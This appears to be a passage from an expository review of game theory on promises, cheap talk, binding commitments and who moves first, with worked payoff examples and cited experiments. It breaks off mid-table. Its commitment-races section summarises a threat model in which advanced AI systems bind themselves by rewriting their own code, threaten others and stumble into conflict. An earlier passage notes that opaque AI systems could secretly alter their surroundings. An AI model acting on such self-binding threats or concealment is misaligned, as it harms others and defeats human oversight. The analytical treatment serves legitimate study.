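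In other versions of the game, how much a speaker must dislike breaking its word in order to keep it depends on what it expects the other player to do. *Cheap Talk Is Not Cheap* (Kirchsteiger, Legros and Aghadadashli, 2021) uses a version in which both players get 22 if they cooperate and 20 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 10 and the other gets 24. A speaker who breaks a promise to cooperate therefore gains 2 if the other player cooperates and 10 if not. A speaker who thinks the other will cooperate with probability p keeps its word only if k, its dislike of breaking it, is greater than 10 − 8p. If k is 5, p must be above 5/8. A person with a moderate dislike of lying may therefore break a promise because they don't trust the other player.

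Even if the speaker keeps its promise, the dilemma remains, because the listener in the joint enterprise does better by slacking whatever it hears. It isn't enough for both partners to dislike lying if each can decide separately whether to promise. That decision then becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma too, in which a partner who expects the other to promise and work does better by saying nothing and slacking.

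A joint commitment removes this problem because neither partner can gain by letting the other commit alone. *Words are not Wind* (2023) defines a joint commitment as one that is valid only if both partners make it. If either refuses, both get 6. If both agree and k is greater than 1, both work and get 7.

A dislike of lying can also make ordinary promises informative. In the full game studied by Kirchsteiger and colleagues, each player is equally likely to be a cooperator, who gains by cooperating if the other does, or a defector, who always gains by defecting. Neither player knows the other's type, but each can promise to cooperate. The model assumes that half the players of each type never break a promise. All cooperators promise, and so do the defectors who are willing to lie, but the other defectors stay silent. A player who receives no promise therefore knows that the other will defect.

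Cooperators average 31.25 in this equilibrium, compared with at most 30 if nobody minded lying. But the whole gain goes to cooperators who are willing to break their word. When the other player is silent, they back out and get 20, while cooperators who keep their word get 10. As a result, those willing to break their word average 32.5, and those who keep it average 30.

In the experiment that accompanied the model, 82 percent of cooperators promised but only 43 percent of defectors did, although promising would have raised the defectors' payoffs too. When promising was free, cooperators' average payoff was 30.8. According to standard theory, a fee of 3 for promising should have helped cooperators, because defectors would be less willing to pay it. Defectors almost stopped promising, but many cooperators stopped too, and the cooperators' average payoff fell to 26.8.

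In *Promises and Endogenous Reneging Costs*, Heller and Sturrock (2020) consider partners who promise each other a level of effort before they start work. In an earlier version of the paper, they find that evolution tends to favour people with intermediate costs of breaking their word, whose promises improve on silence but don't lead to the best possible outcome. In *Pre‐play promises, threats and commitments under partial credibility* (2024), players learn how much it will cost to break a promise only when the time comes to keep it. Both players make promises in equilibrium, and these are partly effective.

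### "I will if you will"

A speaker who doesn't trust itself to keep its word, or whom others don't trust, can hand the decision to something else. It can hire an agent and give it instructions that can't be revoked, sign a contract, or let a computer program act for it. If the instruction is simply "do X", this gives the speaker what a binding announcement would. The instruction can also depend on the other side, which makes a large difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma. These are the listener's payoffs when the speaker is bound:

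| | Listener works | Listener slacks |
|---|---|---|
| **"I will work"** | 7 | 8 |
| **"I will work if you will"** | 7 | 6 |

The plain announcement lets the listener safely exploit the speaker. The conditional one prevents this, because if the listener slacks, the speaker will too. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) likewise argues that the dilemma is solved if one player can commit to cooperating if and only if the other does.

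When two partners act at the same time, it is less clear how one's action can depend on the other's. If both are committed to matching each other, they can keep their commitments by both working or both slacking. If one is committed to matching and the other to doing the opposite, no pair of actions satisfies both commitments. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, give the example of two shops that each advertise a price of 500 dollars and promise to undercut any competitor by 50. The shops can't both keep this promise, because each would have to charge less than the other.

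Their solution is to make each commitment depend on the other side's commitment instead of its action. In their example, a divorcing couple face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each can hire a tough or a flexible lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else, including a spouse without a lawyer. Each type of lawyer has a definite response to every choice the other side could make, so the commitments aren't circular. With the payoffs from the joint enterprise, each side gets 7 if both hire flexible lawyers, and a side that switches to anything else gets at most 6.

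For any two-player game with finitely many actions, Kalai and colleagues construct a set of commitment devices that either player can choose not to use. They prove that equilibria with these devices can produce every feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent.

In the construction, each player submits a plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. The plan assigns a probability to each outcome of the game. If the plans match, the fractional part of the two numbers' sum determines the outcome, using the plan's probabilities. As long as one player chooses its number at random, the other can't influence the draw. If the plans don't match, each player takes its fallback action, chosen to keep the other's best achievable payoff as low as possible. Neither player can gain by proposing a different plan.

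A similar lottery can settle a dispute like the Battle of the Sexes. Kalai and colleagues describe two people who each want an item that can't be divided. Getting it is worth 3, letting the other have it is worth 2, and both get nothing if they can't agree. They sign a contract and each put 1 or 2 in a sealed envelope. The first person gets the item if the numbers match, and the second gets it if they don't. Either person can guarantee an average of 2.5 by choosing at random.

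The theorem doesn't predict which of these equilibria the players will reach. In the joint enterprise, they could get 7 each, one could get 7.5 and the other 6, or they could stay at 6 each. Kalai and colleagues think that two people choosing from a pile of contracts would be unlikely to sign the same one without talking, but fairly likely to if they could talk. Cheap talk can therefore help people choose a contract even in games where it couldn't replace one. In groups, there is also a risk that some members might make a separate deal before signing. *Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026) proves that members have no incentive to do this in a Prisoner's Dilemma with any number of players, if the contract makes cooperation an equilibrium.

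A contract also needs someone to enforce it. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed an alternative in which each player submits a program that can read the other's source code before it acts. A program could, for example, work if the other program is an exact copy of itself and slack if it isn't. If both players submit this program, neither could gain by submitting a different one.

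A program can make an agent's promise credible only if others can read the program and it actually controls what happens. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* points out that AI systems produced by large-scale training may be as opaque to each other as human brains are. They could redesign themselves to be easier to read, but checking that a system hadn't secretly changed something in its surroundings beforehand would take a lot of effort. A more powerful system could inspect the others and vouch for them, but the resources this takes might outweigh the gains from cooperation. Simple automatic mechanisms are easier to verify.

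### If the listener may misread the commitment

A device that binds the speaker also has to be visible to the listener. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even a slight chance of misreading the speaker's action can destroy the advantage of committing first. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example, which has these payoffs (the actions are relabelled here):

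| | Listener does A | Listener does B |
|---|---|---|
| **Speaker does A** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Speaker does B** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The listener wants to match the speaker's action, but the speaker gets 1 more from B than from A whatever the listener does. If they choose at the same time, both do B and get 4. If the speaker can visibly commit to A, the listener does A too, and the speaker gets 5.

Suppose the listener sees the speaker's action correctly only 99 percent of the time. A listener who is certain that the speaker has chosen A will treat any sign of B as an error and do A anyway. But then the speaker can get 6 by switching to B, so the commitment to A fails. In the only equilibrium without randomizing, both players do B, as they would if the listener saw nothing.

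van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on leaving out mixed strategies. In Bagwell's example, there is also an equilibrium in which the speaker does A with probability 0.99. A listener who sees B then can't tell whether the speaker really did B or the signal was wrong, because the two are equally likely. It therefore does A about 49 percent of the time after seeing B, and always does A after seeing A. This gives the speaker just enough reason to choose A, and its expected payoff is about 4.99. With 90 percent accuracy, it would be about 4.88. This equilibrium exists as long as the signal is right at least three quarters of the time.

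Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) reached a similar conclusion for games with several leaders and followers in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*. Barring special coincidences in the payoffs, at least one outcome of the game with perfect observation has a close counterpart when observation is slightly noisy.

It is harder to say which equilibrium people would reach. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory selects the one near full commitment. Schlag (2001) modelled how players learn or evolve, and found that almost all of these processes allow the equilibrium in which the speaker has no advantage.

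Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested a similar game with students, using random draws to decide whether each signal would be right. When 1 percent of signals were wrong, 13 of 20 first movers chose the action corresponding to A in the first round, and 19 did so in the fifth. When 10 percent were wrong, the number rose from 7 to 14. With experience, these players behaved more as van Damme and Hurkens would expect.

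Bagwell's problem also depends on where the error occurs. Suppose the listener hears "I will do A" perfectly, but the device that binds the speaker fails 1 percent of the time and the speaker then does B. The listener expects A with probability 0.99, so it does best to do A, and the speaker gets slightly more than 5 on average. Unlike a listener who might misread the action, this one has no reason to ignore what it hears. A clear promise that occasionally fails can therefore be safer for the speaker than a firm commitment that the listener might misread.

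### Commitments that leave some choice

A commitment may also be perfectly visible but leave the speaker several options. Bizzotto and colleagues give one example in which a firm loses profit because it can commit only to vague ranges of output. In another, two players each choose a point between 0 and 1. They want to be close together, but each also prefers some locations to others. If they choose simultaneously, they can meet at 0, at 1 or in the middle, and the speaker gets a payoff of 1/2 in each case.

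Suppose the speaker must first promise either to go no higher than 3/4 or to go no lower than 1/4. (Many limits other than 3/4 would also work.) If it makes the first promise, the listener may expect it to go to 3/4, and the listener's best reply to that is to go to 1. The speaker would like to follow, but its promise stops it at 3/4, where it gets only about 0.34. The second promise can lead to the same loss in the other direction. Either promise still lets them meet in the middle, so the loss isn't certain, but the speaker can't rule it out.

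The loss in this example is possible because the two ranges overlap, while the firms' loss came from a gap in one of the ranges. Bizzotto and colleagues show that, under some regularity conditions, a gap can cause a loss if the players react strongly enough to each other. It is sufficient for the product of their two reactions to exceed 0.5. Each of the two firms cuts its output by 5/6 of a unit for every extra unit it expects from its rival, so the product is about 0.69.

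The same outcomes can arise when the speaker has already chosen an exact action and a mediator tells the listener only which range it falls in. The listener then has to guess the action within that range, and that guess can hurt the speaker even though the message was true.

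## Who gets to announce first, and what does the other lose?

In the Battle of the Sexes with payoffs of 3 and 1, an agent that announces its favourite place gets 3 and the listener gets 1, compared with 3/4 each in the mixed equilibrium without communication. Both gain, but nine tenths of the joint gain goes to the speaker, and the listener gets 2 less than if it had spoken first. Each agent therefore wants to be the speaker, and both may try unless something stops them.

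### Both announce at once

In *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, Farrell (1987) studied this problem using two firms considering entering a market with room for only one. Before deciding, both firms say "In" or "Out" at the same time. If one says "In" and the other "Out", each does what it said. If both say the same thing, they act as if neither had spoken.

The following figures apply this rule to the Battle of the Sexes and don't come from Farrell's paper. Let p be the probability that a player claims its own favourite place. A player who claims it gets 3 if the other gives way, and falls back on the silent payoff of 3/4 if the other claims too. A player who gives way gets 1 if the other claims, and 3/4 if the other also gives way. Players are willing to choose at random only if both messages are worth the same:

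3(1 − p) + ¾p = p + ¾(1 − p)

This gives p = 0.9, and each player expects a payoff of 0.975. The announcements are compatible only 18 percent of the time. In the other 82 percent, the players play the silent game, where they meet with probability 3/8. Overall, they meet with probability 0.4875, compared with 0.375 if they never talk.

The probability of 0.9 equals the speaker's share of the joint gain, as it does for other payoffs. The more of the gain goes to whoever gets their way, the more often both players claim it and the less their talk achieves. In other equilibria, one player always claims and the other always gives way, but two players with nothing to tell their roles apart can't settle on one of these.

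If the announcements clash, the players could try again. Let V be what each expects if the current round fails. By the same steps as before, the round is worth (3 − V²)/(4 − 2V) to each player. With V = 3/4 this is 0.975, and with V = 0.975 it is about 0.9997. Further rounds bring the value closer to 1 but never above it, because giving way is worth 1 if the other player claims and only V if not, and players who are willing to do either must expect the same from both.

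| Who announces | Chance of meeting | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.375 | 0.75 each |
| Both at once, one round | 0.4875 | 0.975 each |
| Both at once, two rounds | just under 0.5 | 0.9997 each |
| One player, chosen by coin toss | 1 | 2 each |
| One player, fixed in advance | 1 | 3 for the speaker, 1 for the listener |

A player who is never allowed to speak still gets a payoff of 1, slightly more than either player gets when both speak at the same time. Tossing a coin for the right to speak gives each player, on average, about twice as much as any number of rounds of simultaneous talk.

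Farrell shows that cheap talk can't bring complete coordination if the game involves even a little conflict, though the shortfall can be small. If the less preferred meeting were worth 2.9 instead of 1, players who talked for many rounds would meet about 98 percent of the time.

Talk helps in Farrell's model because the firm that stays out also gets something. Rasmusen (2001), in *Notes on Item 30*, points out that Farrell assumes a firm does better by staying out when its rival enters than when both stay out. Ordinarily, a firm that stays out would get nothing in either case. Rasmusen suggests that the assumption could hold if the firms also compete in another market, and entering the first would raise the rival's costs in the second. If a firm gained nothing from its rival's entry, it would have no reason to say "Out". Both firms would then always say "In", and the announcements would achieve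 nothing.

### If players don't reason their way to an equilibrium

In Farrell's model, each player randomizes in the proportions that leave the other indifferent between actions. Crawford doubts that people facing a new game do this, and reanalyzes the problem with the level-k model. Without announcements, a level-1 player chooses its own favourite, a level-2 player expects this and chooses the other player's favourite, and the choice continues to alternate with each higher level.

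If half the players are at level 1 and half at level 2, two players meet half the time without communicating. With payoffs of 3 and 1, the average payoff is 1, as much as Farrell's players could get from endless rounds of talk. But level-1 players expect 1.5 and level-2 players only 0.5, because level-2 players always give way. Crawford compares the more sophisticated level-2 players to Stackelberg followers, although no one has announced or committed to anything.

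Crawford finds that level-k players coordinate more often with one round of simultaneous messages than without communication. They probably also coordinate more often than in Farrell's equilibrium, unless their preferences are very close. More rounds help further but don't guarantee coordination. In *Let's talk it over*, which develops this analysis, Crawford concludes that such agreements don't reflect a full meeting of minds.

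Real conversation may work better than both models predict. Crawford thinks people probably solve such problems much more efficiently outside the laboratory, especially when they can use ordinary language. One-way messages worked better than two-way messages in the experiments in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game* and in *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information* (Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2025).

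### A conversation with no last round

A deadline gives both players a reason to hold out. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019), in *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, recall Schelling's argument about bargaining in which both sides have identical opportunities to communicate. If time is limited, there must be a last moment when each side has to act without hearing from the other. If both know how that last stage would end, neither will accept less beforehand than they would get then.

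In the economist Julian Jamison's model, there is no last moment to speak because the players can talk for as long as they like. They start with a shared forecast of what each will do, perhaps based on custom, and both announce an action in every round. At first, an announcement is credible if the action is part of some equilibrium. After that, it must be close to a best reply to either the other player's forecast action or what the other has been announcing. Each credible announcement shifts the forecast slightly, and either player can discard what has been said and start again.

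If the conversation settles, it settles at a Nash equilibrium. Jamison also shows that if both players avoid ways of talking that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, a two-player conversation normally ends at an efficient equilibrium. In the Battle of the Sexes, a player whose favourite place is already expected can keep insisting on it and get a payoff of 3. A player who says nothing lets the other steer the forecast, so both have a reason to talk.

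If the forecast favours neither place, two players who always insist may end up in the mixed equilibrium, which is bad for both. They do better if each gives way with a very small probability in every round, because eventually one of them does and they meet. If both are equally likely to give way first, each expects a payoff of about 2, the same as from a coin toss, though the conversation takes longer.

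This result depends on talk being unlimited and not reducing anyone's payoff. If each round of talk did reduce payoffs, a long contest over who gives way could use up the gain. Jamison also assumes that listeners give at least a little weight to credible announcements, which rules out Farrell and Rabin's listener who ignores everything.

### When it is better to follow

Announcing first doesn't always help. In Matching Pennies, a player who reveals a single action loses to one who waits. Economists have studied the choice between leading and following most closely in markets with two firms, where the better role often depends on whether the firms choose quantities or prices.

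Two numerical examples, made up for this report, show the difference. In the first, two firms with no costs choose how much of the same product to make, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If they choose simultaneously, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one firm chooses first and the other sees its choice, the first makes 6 units and earns 18, while the second makes only 3 and earns 9.

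In the second example, the firms set prices for similar products. The number of units each firm sells is 42 minus its own price plus half its rival's price. If they choose simultaneously, both charge 28. If one firm leads, it charges 30 and the follower charges 28.50.

| | Simultaneous choice | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firms choose quantities** | 16 each | 18 | 9 |
| **Firms choose prices** | 784 each | 787.50 | 812.25 |

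The price leader gains a little by announcing a high price, because its rival then raises its price. The follower undercuts the leader and gains eight times as much. Both firms are better off than if neither had announced a price, but each would prefer the other to do it.

von Stengel (2010), in *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games*, proved that one of these two patterns must occur in a broad class of such games. The game must be symmetric and have a single symmetric equilibrium. It must also be true that, as long as a firm gives its best reply, a change in the rival's action in one direction always helps it and a change in the other direction always hurts it. The follower then gets either more than the leader or less than it would have got from simultaneous choice. It never gets an amount in between.

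The follower's result depends on which way the leader moves from the simultaneous outcome. If the move hurts the follower, the follower earns less than it would have in the simultaneous outcome. The price rise to 30 helps the follower, which can give its best reply to a rival charging 30. The leader faces a rival charging only 28.50, and even the best reply to that price would earn less than the follower gets.

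The listener's payoff in the Battle of the Sexes does fall in the gap, since 1 is less than the speaker's 3 but more than 3/4. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the game doesn't meet the last condition. As the other player becomes more likely to insist on its own favourite, the payoff from a best reply first falls from 3 to 3/4 and then rises to 1. The listener may dislike the speaker's choice but is still better off than if nobody had announced anything, whereas the follower in the quantity game is worse off.

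In the earlier version of the paper, von Stengel (2003) suggests that firms in such games will find it hard to agree on the order of moves, because both want to go first or both want to go second. A difference between the firms, such as in their costs, may settle the order. One argument is that the firm with lower costs will lead in both kinds of market, because committing to a quantity is riskier for the high-cost firm and waiting for the other to name a price is riskier for the low-cost firm.

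### Both commit at once

If both firms in the quantity game commit to the leader's output, they produce 12 units between them, the price falls to zero and they earn nothing. If both firms in the price game commit to the leader's price of 30, each earns 810, more than either would have earned as the only leader.

Players who commit simultaneously can reduce the danger by ruling out some actions instead of naming one. Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2006), in *Bilateral Commitment*, study games in which each player first limits itself to a range of actions, for example by setting a minimum price or a maximum tax rate. Both players see these limits, and then each chooses an action within its own range. A general who burns a bridge behind his troops makes this kind of commitment, because he rules out retreat without deciding what else to do.

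If each player could only commit to a single action or keep all its options, the only possible outcomes would be the ordinary equilibria and some of the outcomes in which one player leads and the other follows. Letting players commit to ranges of actions allows many more outcomes. Unless the result is an ordinary equilibrium, at least one player ends up at the edge of its own range. In the price example, a leader that has promised to charge at least 30 would like to cut its price to about 28.13 once the follower has chosen 28.50. The promise prevents this, so "I won't charge less than 30" works as well as "I will charge 30".

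Bade and colleagues prove that these commitments almost never lead to an efficient outcome, such as both firms in the price example charging 42 and earning 882 each. Committing in several small steps doesn't help, because it produces the same set of outcomes as committing once.

Both sides can still gain compared with no commitment. They clearly can if the leader and the follower would both do better than in simultaneous play, as in the price example. When leading and following wouldn't help both players, Bade and colleagues show that committing to ranges can't either, in games where each player benefits when the other does more and responds by doing more itself. But they also give an example outside this class in which ranges do help both. They suggest that two countries could use such limits to slow a race to the bottom in tax rates. Their results cover actions on a continuous scale, such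 as prices or taxes, and don't apply to a choice between two meeting places.

### Commitment races

In Farrell's model, two players whose announcements clash can still play the silent game, but players whose binding commitments clash cannot. Suppose each player in the Battle of the Sexes can either commit to its favourite place immediately or wait to see what the other does. If only one commits, the other follows, and the player who committed gets 3 while the follower gets 1. If both wait, they play the silent game and expect 3/4 each. If both commit, they go to different places and get nothing.

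Each player commits with probability 9/13 (about 0.69) and expects a payoff of 12/13 (about 0.92), by a calculation like the one for announcements. Both commit 48 percent of the time. They do better than in silence but slightly worse than the 0.975 they would expect from a round of cheap talk, so in this case being able to go back on an announcement helps both players.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents would rush into such commitments if they choose only by expected consequences and don't care how the present situation came about. Kokotajlo calls these agents both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who might give in and is unlikely to retaliate, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless their reputation matters enough. If two of them play Chicken, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins.

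An agent can gain by committing before it has thought much about its opponent, which can make it "first" even if it doesn't commit earlier in time. Each agent gradually learns about the other while making its own choices, and adapts to the commitments it has learned about so far. An agent that hasn't yet considered what its opponent will do has nothing to adapt to. If the opponent then learns of that agent's commitment, the opponent will adapt to it.

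The agents would do better as a group if they learned more before committing, but each wants to avoid being the one that has to adapt. Kokotajlo argues that even a capable agent may not see the danger in time to choose a more sensible commitment, because the pressure to commit early means committing with less knowledge.

One of Kokotajlo's examples involves two advanced AI systems that separately decide to punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, while the other judges demands by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both solutions are standard proposals for dividing a gain fairly, but they sometimes recommend different splits. When the systems meet, each sees the other's demand as bullying, and their commitments force them into a war neither wanted.

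Another objection is that people rarely carry out devastating threats. Kokotajlo thinks AI systems might do so more easily, because they could bind themselves by changing their own code and might have less reason to worry about their reputation. People often can't bind themselves, which can protect them from their own worst ideas. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and it was fortunate that she couldn't credibly commit to it.

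An opponent can also refuse to find out about a commitment. In Chicken, a driver who is visibly blindfolded won't react if the other driver throws out their steering wheel, so the other driver gains nothing by doing so. But if the other driver doesn't notice the blindfold and throws out the wheel, the two may still crash.

Kokotajlo presents the argument tentatively and isn't sure the problem is large. The argument is strongest for agents that can bind themselves irrevocably before they meet and have no reputation to protect. It is weaker for two friends choosing where to spend the evening, who can usually change their minds after a clash.

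### When predicting the other is a disadvantage

An agent that is too good at prediction may be unable to avoid learning what the other will do. The page *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes an example that Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein took from Vladimir Slepnev. A human and a computer program each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars it wrote down. Otherwise, both get nothing.

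The human knows that the program can simulate them perfectly. They reason that if they write 9, the program will predict it and write 1, since any higher number would leave it with nothing. So the human writes 9 and gets 9 dollars, while the program gets 1. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that better prediction can make an agent worse off.

The program's prediction of the human's number has the same effect as an honest announcement, even though nobody speaks in this game. One commenter points out that the result would be the same if the human showed their number and left the room before the program chose. Every pair of numbers that adds up to 10 is an equilibrium, so the payoffs don't favour 9 and 1 over 5 and 5. The human gets 9 because only the program's choice depends on what the other player does.

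The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. In a smaller version of the game, the numbers can't add up to more than 3, and each player in effect chooses between 1 and 2. If the predictor is right with probability p, the other player expects 2p from demanding 2 and is sure to get 1 from demanding 1. Demanding 2 is therefore better whenever the predictor is right more than half the time.

The program loses only if it takes the human's number as given. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who works on decision theory, says a capable agent doesn't have to. Suppose someone demands 6 dollars out of 10 and the agent thinks 5 would be fair. Yudkowsky's agent accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the person demanding 6 gets slightly less than 5 dollars on average. By the same rule, it would accept a demand for 9 with a probability slightly below 5/9. A person who foresees this does better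 by asking for 5, and committing earlier doesn't help.

This policy protects the agent only if it influences what others demand. Against someone who has already committed to demanding $9, the agent expects about $0.56 instead of the $1 it could have had by giving in. An agent that looks only at the consequences from that point on would accept the $1, so Yudkowsky's agent isn't a consequentialist in Kokotajlo's narrow sense. Listeners who reject splits they consider unfair behave similarly.

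Critics reply that the demander can use the same reasoning. Someone who believes that 6 is their fair share could adopt a policy of punishing anyone who insists on 5, hoping that others will adapt. Either policy can work only against an opponent who responds to it. Random acceptance at least limits the damage from a small disagreement, since a demand for 6 fails only slightly more than one time in six. Yudkowsky acknowledges that he has described what a solution should look like but doesn't know how to derive one from first principles.

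### Who do people expect to go first?

The order of moves can affect people's choices even when it doesn't change what they know. Isoni and colleagues cite experiments from the 1990s on versions of the Battle of the Sexes in which the instructions described one player as moving first. The second player couldn't see the first player's choice, so strategically they were still choosing simultaneously. Players still used the description to coordinate. A description that both players can see may partly serve as an announcement, by suggesting whose turn it is to decide.

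Cues of this kind become less reliable when interests conflict. Isoni and colleagues report that in some earlier experiments, where both players had to pick the same option, payoff differences of as little as 2 percent made people coordinate less often than if they had chosen at random. In their own experiment, they hid the exact payoffs to make the conflict less obvious. When players knew only their own payoffs, they did not ignore them, and they coordinated no better than in an ordinary Battle of the Sexes.

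Beliefs about who is the better thinker can also break the tie. *Coordination and Sophistication* (Alaoui, Janezic and Penta, 2022) predicts that the player whom both consider less sophisticated will tend to get the outcome they prefer. In its model, thinking takes effort, and each player stops when it no longer seems worthwhile. If the two places differ enough in value, players are more likely to stop at their own favourite. The more sophisticated player expects the other to have done so and goes to the other's favourite. The beliefs can be wrong, as long as the players agree on who is less sophisticated.

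To test this, Alaoui and colleagues gave people a test of strategic thinking and labelled them by their scores. The highest and lowest scorers then played the Battle of the Sexes, knowing their partner's label. Each player's less preferred meeting was worth 50 to them, and their preferred one was worth 51 in one version of the game and 70 in the other.

High scorers yielded to low scorers more often than to each other, especially when the favourite was worth 70. Low scorers played about the same way against everyone. As a result, pairs with different labels coordinated more often than pairs with the same label, and the extra meetings were at the low scorer's favourite place.

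This looks like a first-mover advantage, as if the low scorer had committed by refusing to think any further. Alaoui and colleagues tested that explanation with a second game, in which both players lose something if each insists on their own favourite. If low scorers were in effect moving first, they should still get their way, because a follower has even more reason to avoid a clash. The model instead predicts that high scorers will give way less to low scorers than to each other, because players are now less likely to stop thinking at the point where they insist. Alaoui and colleagues report that the results didn't fit a first-mover advantage, and they also rejected the idea that players had simply treated one of the labels as a cue.

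## When will a listener refuse an announcement as unfair?

People sometimes turn down a gain because the other person would gain much more, and a speaker that ignores this can end up with nothing. In the Battle of the Sexes, a speaker that announces its own favourite place gets 3 if the listener follows, and the listener gets 1. The calculations so far have assumed that the listener follows, since it would get nothing by going elsewhere, but it may refuse if it considers this split unfair.

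### How much the listener minds being behind

The economists Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, describe such people with a simple formula. If an agent gets x and the other gets y, the agent's utility is

x − a × (the amount by which y exceeds x) − b × (the amount by which x exceeds y).

The weight a measures how much the agent dislikes being behind, and b how much it dislikes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that b is at least 0, less than 1 and no greater than a, but they set no upper limit on a. Someone with b = 1 would throw away a dollar to reduce their lead by a dollar, which seems implausible.

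In the Battle of the Sexes, a listener who follows the speaker gets 1 and is 2 behind, so its utility is 1 − 2a. If it refuses, both get 0 and nobody is behind, so it refuses if a is greater than 1/2. The formula gives the same threshold. Refusing lowers the listener's payoff by 1 and the speaker's by 3, and an agent that is behind will give up a dollar if doing so costs the other at least (1 + a)/a dollars, which is 3 when a = 1/2.

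The threshold depends on the payoffs. With Crawford's payoffs of 2 and 1, the listener refuses only if a is greater than 1. Applying the threshold also requires comparing the two sides' payoffs. That is easy with money in a laboratory, where strangers get their roles at random and an equal split is the obvious standard. It is much harder to say whether one friend enjoys the ballet three times as much as the other.

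The speaker can avoid refusal by announcing the listener's favourite place instead. The listener then gets 3 − 2b, which is always more than 1, so it follows and the speaker gets 1. A speaker who cares only about its own payoff should announce its own favourite only if 3f is greater than 1, where f is the probability that the listener would follow it there, so it should give way if it expects more than two thirds of listeners to refuse.

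Fehr and Schmidt chose values of a to match earlier bargaining experiments. In *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, Nunnari and Pozzi (2022) report these values as 0 for 30 percent of people, 0.5 for another 30 percent, 1 for another 30 percent and 4 for the remaining 10 percent. Among such listeners, 30 percent would follow the speaker, 40 percent would refuse and 30 percent would be indifferent. The speaker's expected payoff from announcing its favourite is 1.8 if the indifferent listeners follow but 0.9 if they refuse, slightly less than it would get by giving way.

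Nunnari and Pozzi combined 289 estimates of the two weights from 40 articles. Their average for a is 0.467, with a 95 percent probability that the true value is between 0.302 and 0.642. That range includes the threshold of 1/2, so a speaker can't tell from the average what to expect. The estimates also vary widely, and about 40 percent of those for a are zero or negative. Estimates tend to be higher when people play against each other than when they make individual decisions, perhaps because people also react to the other player's intentions, which Fehr and Schmidt's formula leaves out.

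When a is above 1/2 for both players, they can't coordinate by announcing a place. Neither would go to the other's favourite, so they miss each other whether or not one of them makes an announcement. A coin toss wouldn't help if they judged only the result, because the loser would still get 2 less than the winner. It would help if they thought a fair toss made the result fair.

### Offering a larger share

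The speaker may do better by adding something for the listener, as in "I'm going to my favourite, and I'll buy dinner". Suppose the speaker is certain to keep this promise, and dinner transfers t from the speaker's payoff to the listener's. The speaker then gets 3 − t and the listener gets 1 + t. By Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the listener accepts if its share of the total is at least a/(1 + 2a). This minimum is 1/4 when a = 1/2, 1/3 when a = 1 and 4/9 when a = 4, and it is always less than half.

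The table uses Fehr and Schmidt's values of a and assumes that indifferent listeners accept:

| Transfer | Speaker's payoff if accepted | Listener's payoff if accepted | Listeners who accept | Speaker's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 60% | 1.8 |
| 1/3 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 90% | 2.4 |
| 7/9 | 2.22 | 1.78 | 100% | 2.22 |

The speaker does best with the middle offer. It gives up a ninth of its payoff and persuades half as many listeners again to come. (Adding a tiny amount to each transfer would remove the need to assume anything about indifferent listeners.)

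With a transfer, the speaker is in effect playing an ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder part of a fixed sum. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed; otherwise neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, so the proposer would offer almost nothing.

Experiments in many countries contradict this prediction. According to Fehr and Schmidt, almost nobody offers more than 50 percent or less than 20 percent, and in almost every study the vast majority of offers are between 40 and 50 percent. Responders often reject low offers, and tend to reject lower offers more often. These patterns persist when the sums are fairly large.

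With the values of a above, even a proposer who cares only about money does best to offer a third, so high offers don't have to come from generosity. Fehr and Schmidt set b at 0 for 30 percent of people, 0.25 for another 30 percent and 0.6 for the remaining 40 percent. Proposers with a b of 0.25 do best to offer 4/9, and those with a b of 0.6 do best to offer half. The formula therefore puts 70 percent of offers between 40 and 50 percent of the money, much as in the experiments. But Fehr and Schmidt chose the weights to fit ultimatum games, so this agreement is not an independent test.

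People who reject unequal offers in this game may accept them in a market. Suppose the speaker in the Battle of the Sexes needs only one companion and can choose among several listeners. A listener who refuses gets nothing, while the speaker still gets 3 by going with someone else. Refusing leaves the listener further behind the speaker than accepting would, so even a listener who strongly dislikes inequality has a reason to accept. Fehr and Schmidt show that under some competitive conditions, one selfish player can lead many fair-minded ones to behave selfishly too.

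### Followers who punish large outputs

Firms that announce their output face a similar risk. In *To commit or not to commit*, Huck, Müller and Normann (1999) had students play firms in a market where the price was 30 minus the total output and each unit cost 6 to make. If both firms choose at the same time, each does best to make 8 units and earns 64. If one firm first commits to 12 units, its rival's best reply is 6, and the first firm earns 72 while the rival earns 36.

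In each round, each firm could commit to an output immediately or wait to see what the other did. Commitments were binding, so a follower had no reason to doubt them. Thirty students played 30 rounds with outputs from 3 to 15, and another 40 played 10 rounds with only 6, 8 or 12 to choose from. The computer paired them at random in every round.

These are the followers' replies in the simpler version:

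| Leader's output | Follower chose 6 | Follower chose 8 | Follower chose 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
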